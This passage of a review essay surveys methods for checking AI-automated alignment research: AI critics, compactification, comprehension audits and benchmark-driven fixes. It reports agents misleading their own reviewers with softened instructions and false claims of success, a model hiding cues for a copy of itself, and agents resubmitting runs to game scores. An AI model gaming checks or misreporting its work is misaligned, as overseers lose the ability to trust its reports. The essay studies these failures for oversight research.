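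Human experts may do this too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. In some comments, they called an objection reasonable while admitting that they were not experts in the analysis. A shared critique might also push reviewers towards the same view. In a small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is weak evidence, but if people do follow a shared critique, their agreement is not evidence that the critique is right. The AI found no faults when it checked its own critique.

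*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial with 50 students. As a sensible safeguard, each student will finish an independent review before either seeing AI feedback or working alone for the same extra time. The trial will measure whether the feedback helps students find major problems without raising more false ones.

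The critic itself may also be easy to fool. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that using a separate copy of a model as a reviewer helps, especially in simpler cases and when the instructions tell it not to trust existing write-ups. But four problems kept recurring:

- When an AI agent launches its own reviewer, it sometimes writes instructions that lead to a less critical review.
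- Agents sometimes write reports that convince the reviewer they have achieved something when they haven't. This occasionally happens even when the reviewer is looking for the exact type of cheating involved.
- The reviewer's rating can be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheat achieve less but look better.
- Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them to look for it and describes what kind.

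A person can reduce some of these problems by writing the reviewer's instructions and listing the types of cheating to look for. The third problem is harder to fix, because someone using an AI reviewer to choose among several plans may end up with the one whose faults are hardest to spot. Greenblatt was describing personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks, and newer models may behave better. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but that something similar would very likely persist on work that is very hard to check.

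### Condensing many papers into a few

A critic of one paper may not notice that the paper shares a false assumption with nine others. Bowkis and colleagues, who raised the problem of correlated errors, suggested a partial remedy in May 2026 that they call compactification. An agent would periodically write a small number of new studies that capture the findings of a larger body of research. A second agent would read only the new studies and predict the conclusions of the original papers. Developers could train the first agent to write studies that make these predictions more accurate. People would then check the few new studies.

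The score is the main advantage over just picking out the key papers. But Bowkis and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and the score measures agreement with the original papers, not truth. Suppose the papers reach 100 yes/no conclusions, and ten are wrong because of a shared assumption. The second agent could predict all 100 conclusions and earn a perfect score if the new studies repeat the assumption, but if they expose the error, it might give the true answer each time and score only 90%. Training on this score would therefore favour repeating the error.

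The human check would have to make up for this. It might, because an assumption that ten papers each mention in passing could be the central premise of one new study, where a reviewer is more likely to question it. Someone would still have to test the assumption, because condensing the papers does not make it more likely to be true.

The two agents might also be too alike. In one MONA experiment, a model learned to pass a forbidden detail to a frozen copy of itself. A model trained on the prediction score could similarly put cues in its studies that help a related model but mean nothing to people. Using an unrelated model to make the predictions would reduce this risk.

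Bowkis and colleagues also suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. To test compactification, researchers could use the same exercise, planting a false assumption in a collection and seeing whether people who read only the condensed version notice it.

### Testing whether people understand the work

A condensed study is of little use to someone who doesn't understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible for AI-written work at leading AI companies understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before notifying anyone. They would then question the people responsible at short notice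 for up to about ninety minutes, much like examiners at a thesis defence. Those people could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

At least one person would have to adequately explain each important aspect of the work. The team would need to understand the design, code and process thoroughly and be familiar with the results. Nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since researchers often can't. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood the work.

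Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share f of all the work would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Finding one failure reveals a problem, but not which unaudited work shares it.

Bodkin and colleagues give two invented examples. In the first, a team's software ranks trained models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team lead says the ranking leaves out runs that stop early, but the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. The team fails because nobody knew this or could tell whether an unfinished run had already ranked first.

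In the second example, an engineer gets a surprising benchmark result, runs the test again, reports only the second run, and then admits having no good reason to exclude the first. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the engineer understands what happened. Under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement are not failures of comprehension. This keeps the purpose of the audit clear, but a pass is weak evidence that the conclusions are right.

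The method has not yet had a real-world trial, but Bodkin and colleagues have evidence that people are paying less attention to code. In open-source AI projects, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

The proposed pilot would include at least 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. Because each audit takes so long, the method saves expert time only if most work is never audited. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if every team passed, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

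### Letting benchmarks decide

Companies could instead limit automated research to problems where benchmarks show whether a solution works. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported an Anthropic study of ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, the study worked like this:

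1. People choose three to five benchmarks, inspecting samples by hand, and set aside another that the agents never see.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier work. Each proposes a way to train the fault out of a small model and describes it in a short paper, which nobody can change once results arrive.
3. AI monitors read the code. They block methods that use benchmark data, copy a stronger model's answers or differ from the description.
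4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it. The agents see one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is stricter than an ordinary average. If a method achieves 90%, 90% and 10% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks, the average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If a method fails to improve on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

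The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to larger models and mostly persisted when another AI model tested the trained models in conversation.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents did just as well without a human idea to start from, so for these problems expert time may be better spent on choosing benchmarks than on suggesting methods.

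In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score of an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to 65%. The released version scored 72%. This result is harder to interpret because Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of conversational audit that produced the score.

The study also shows that a pass can hide sizable drops in scores. A method failed the check on general abilities only if a score fell by more than the margin of error, roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods all passed, yet the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The team writes that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

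A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of these produced a winning method. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the team warns that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

The benchmarks are the larger limitation. The team points out that new or rare faults may have no benchmark, and that some faults may appear only during days of work, which would make each test slow. It also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The team considers this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. But people still choose the benchmarks, and a poor choice could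 make a bad fix look good.

### When no benchmark exists

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improved, as in the Anthropic study. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and new experiments or formal proof can help settle disputes. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could test it.

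There is some evidence that a few well-placed human decisions help in normal science. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of having AI agents carry out studies using four health and population datasets. In the first, the agents did everything. In the second, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the argument that the data could show cause and effect, and publication. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs of the first version and 16 of 100 runs of the second.

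A smaller follow-up suggested that both the fixed programs and the human decisions contributed. The causal argument was still the hardest part. It was not credible in 35 of the 100 runs with human approval, though not all of these counted as critical failures.

Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. In alignment, this research includes overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe. A critic can still suggest what the largest weakness in such an argument is, but the reviewer may be unable to determine whether the objection is right. Leike similarly finds it easier to imagine a persuasive AI-written manifesto that is hard to refute than an equally persuasive false claim about mathematics or data. But Leike doubts that preventing the most serious risks will require solving many new philosophical problems.

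Carlsmith expects that making superintelligence safe will take more conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers mainly through empirical work. Automated empirical research could then help improve the methods for judging conceptual arguments. In one test Carlsmith suggests, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help lets those people spot them. This would directly test largest-weakness critique on conceptual work, but only for the kinds of mistake that researchers already know how to plant.
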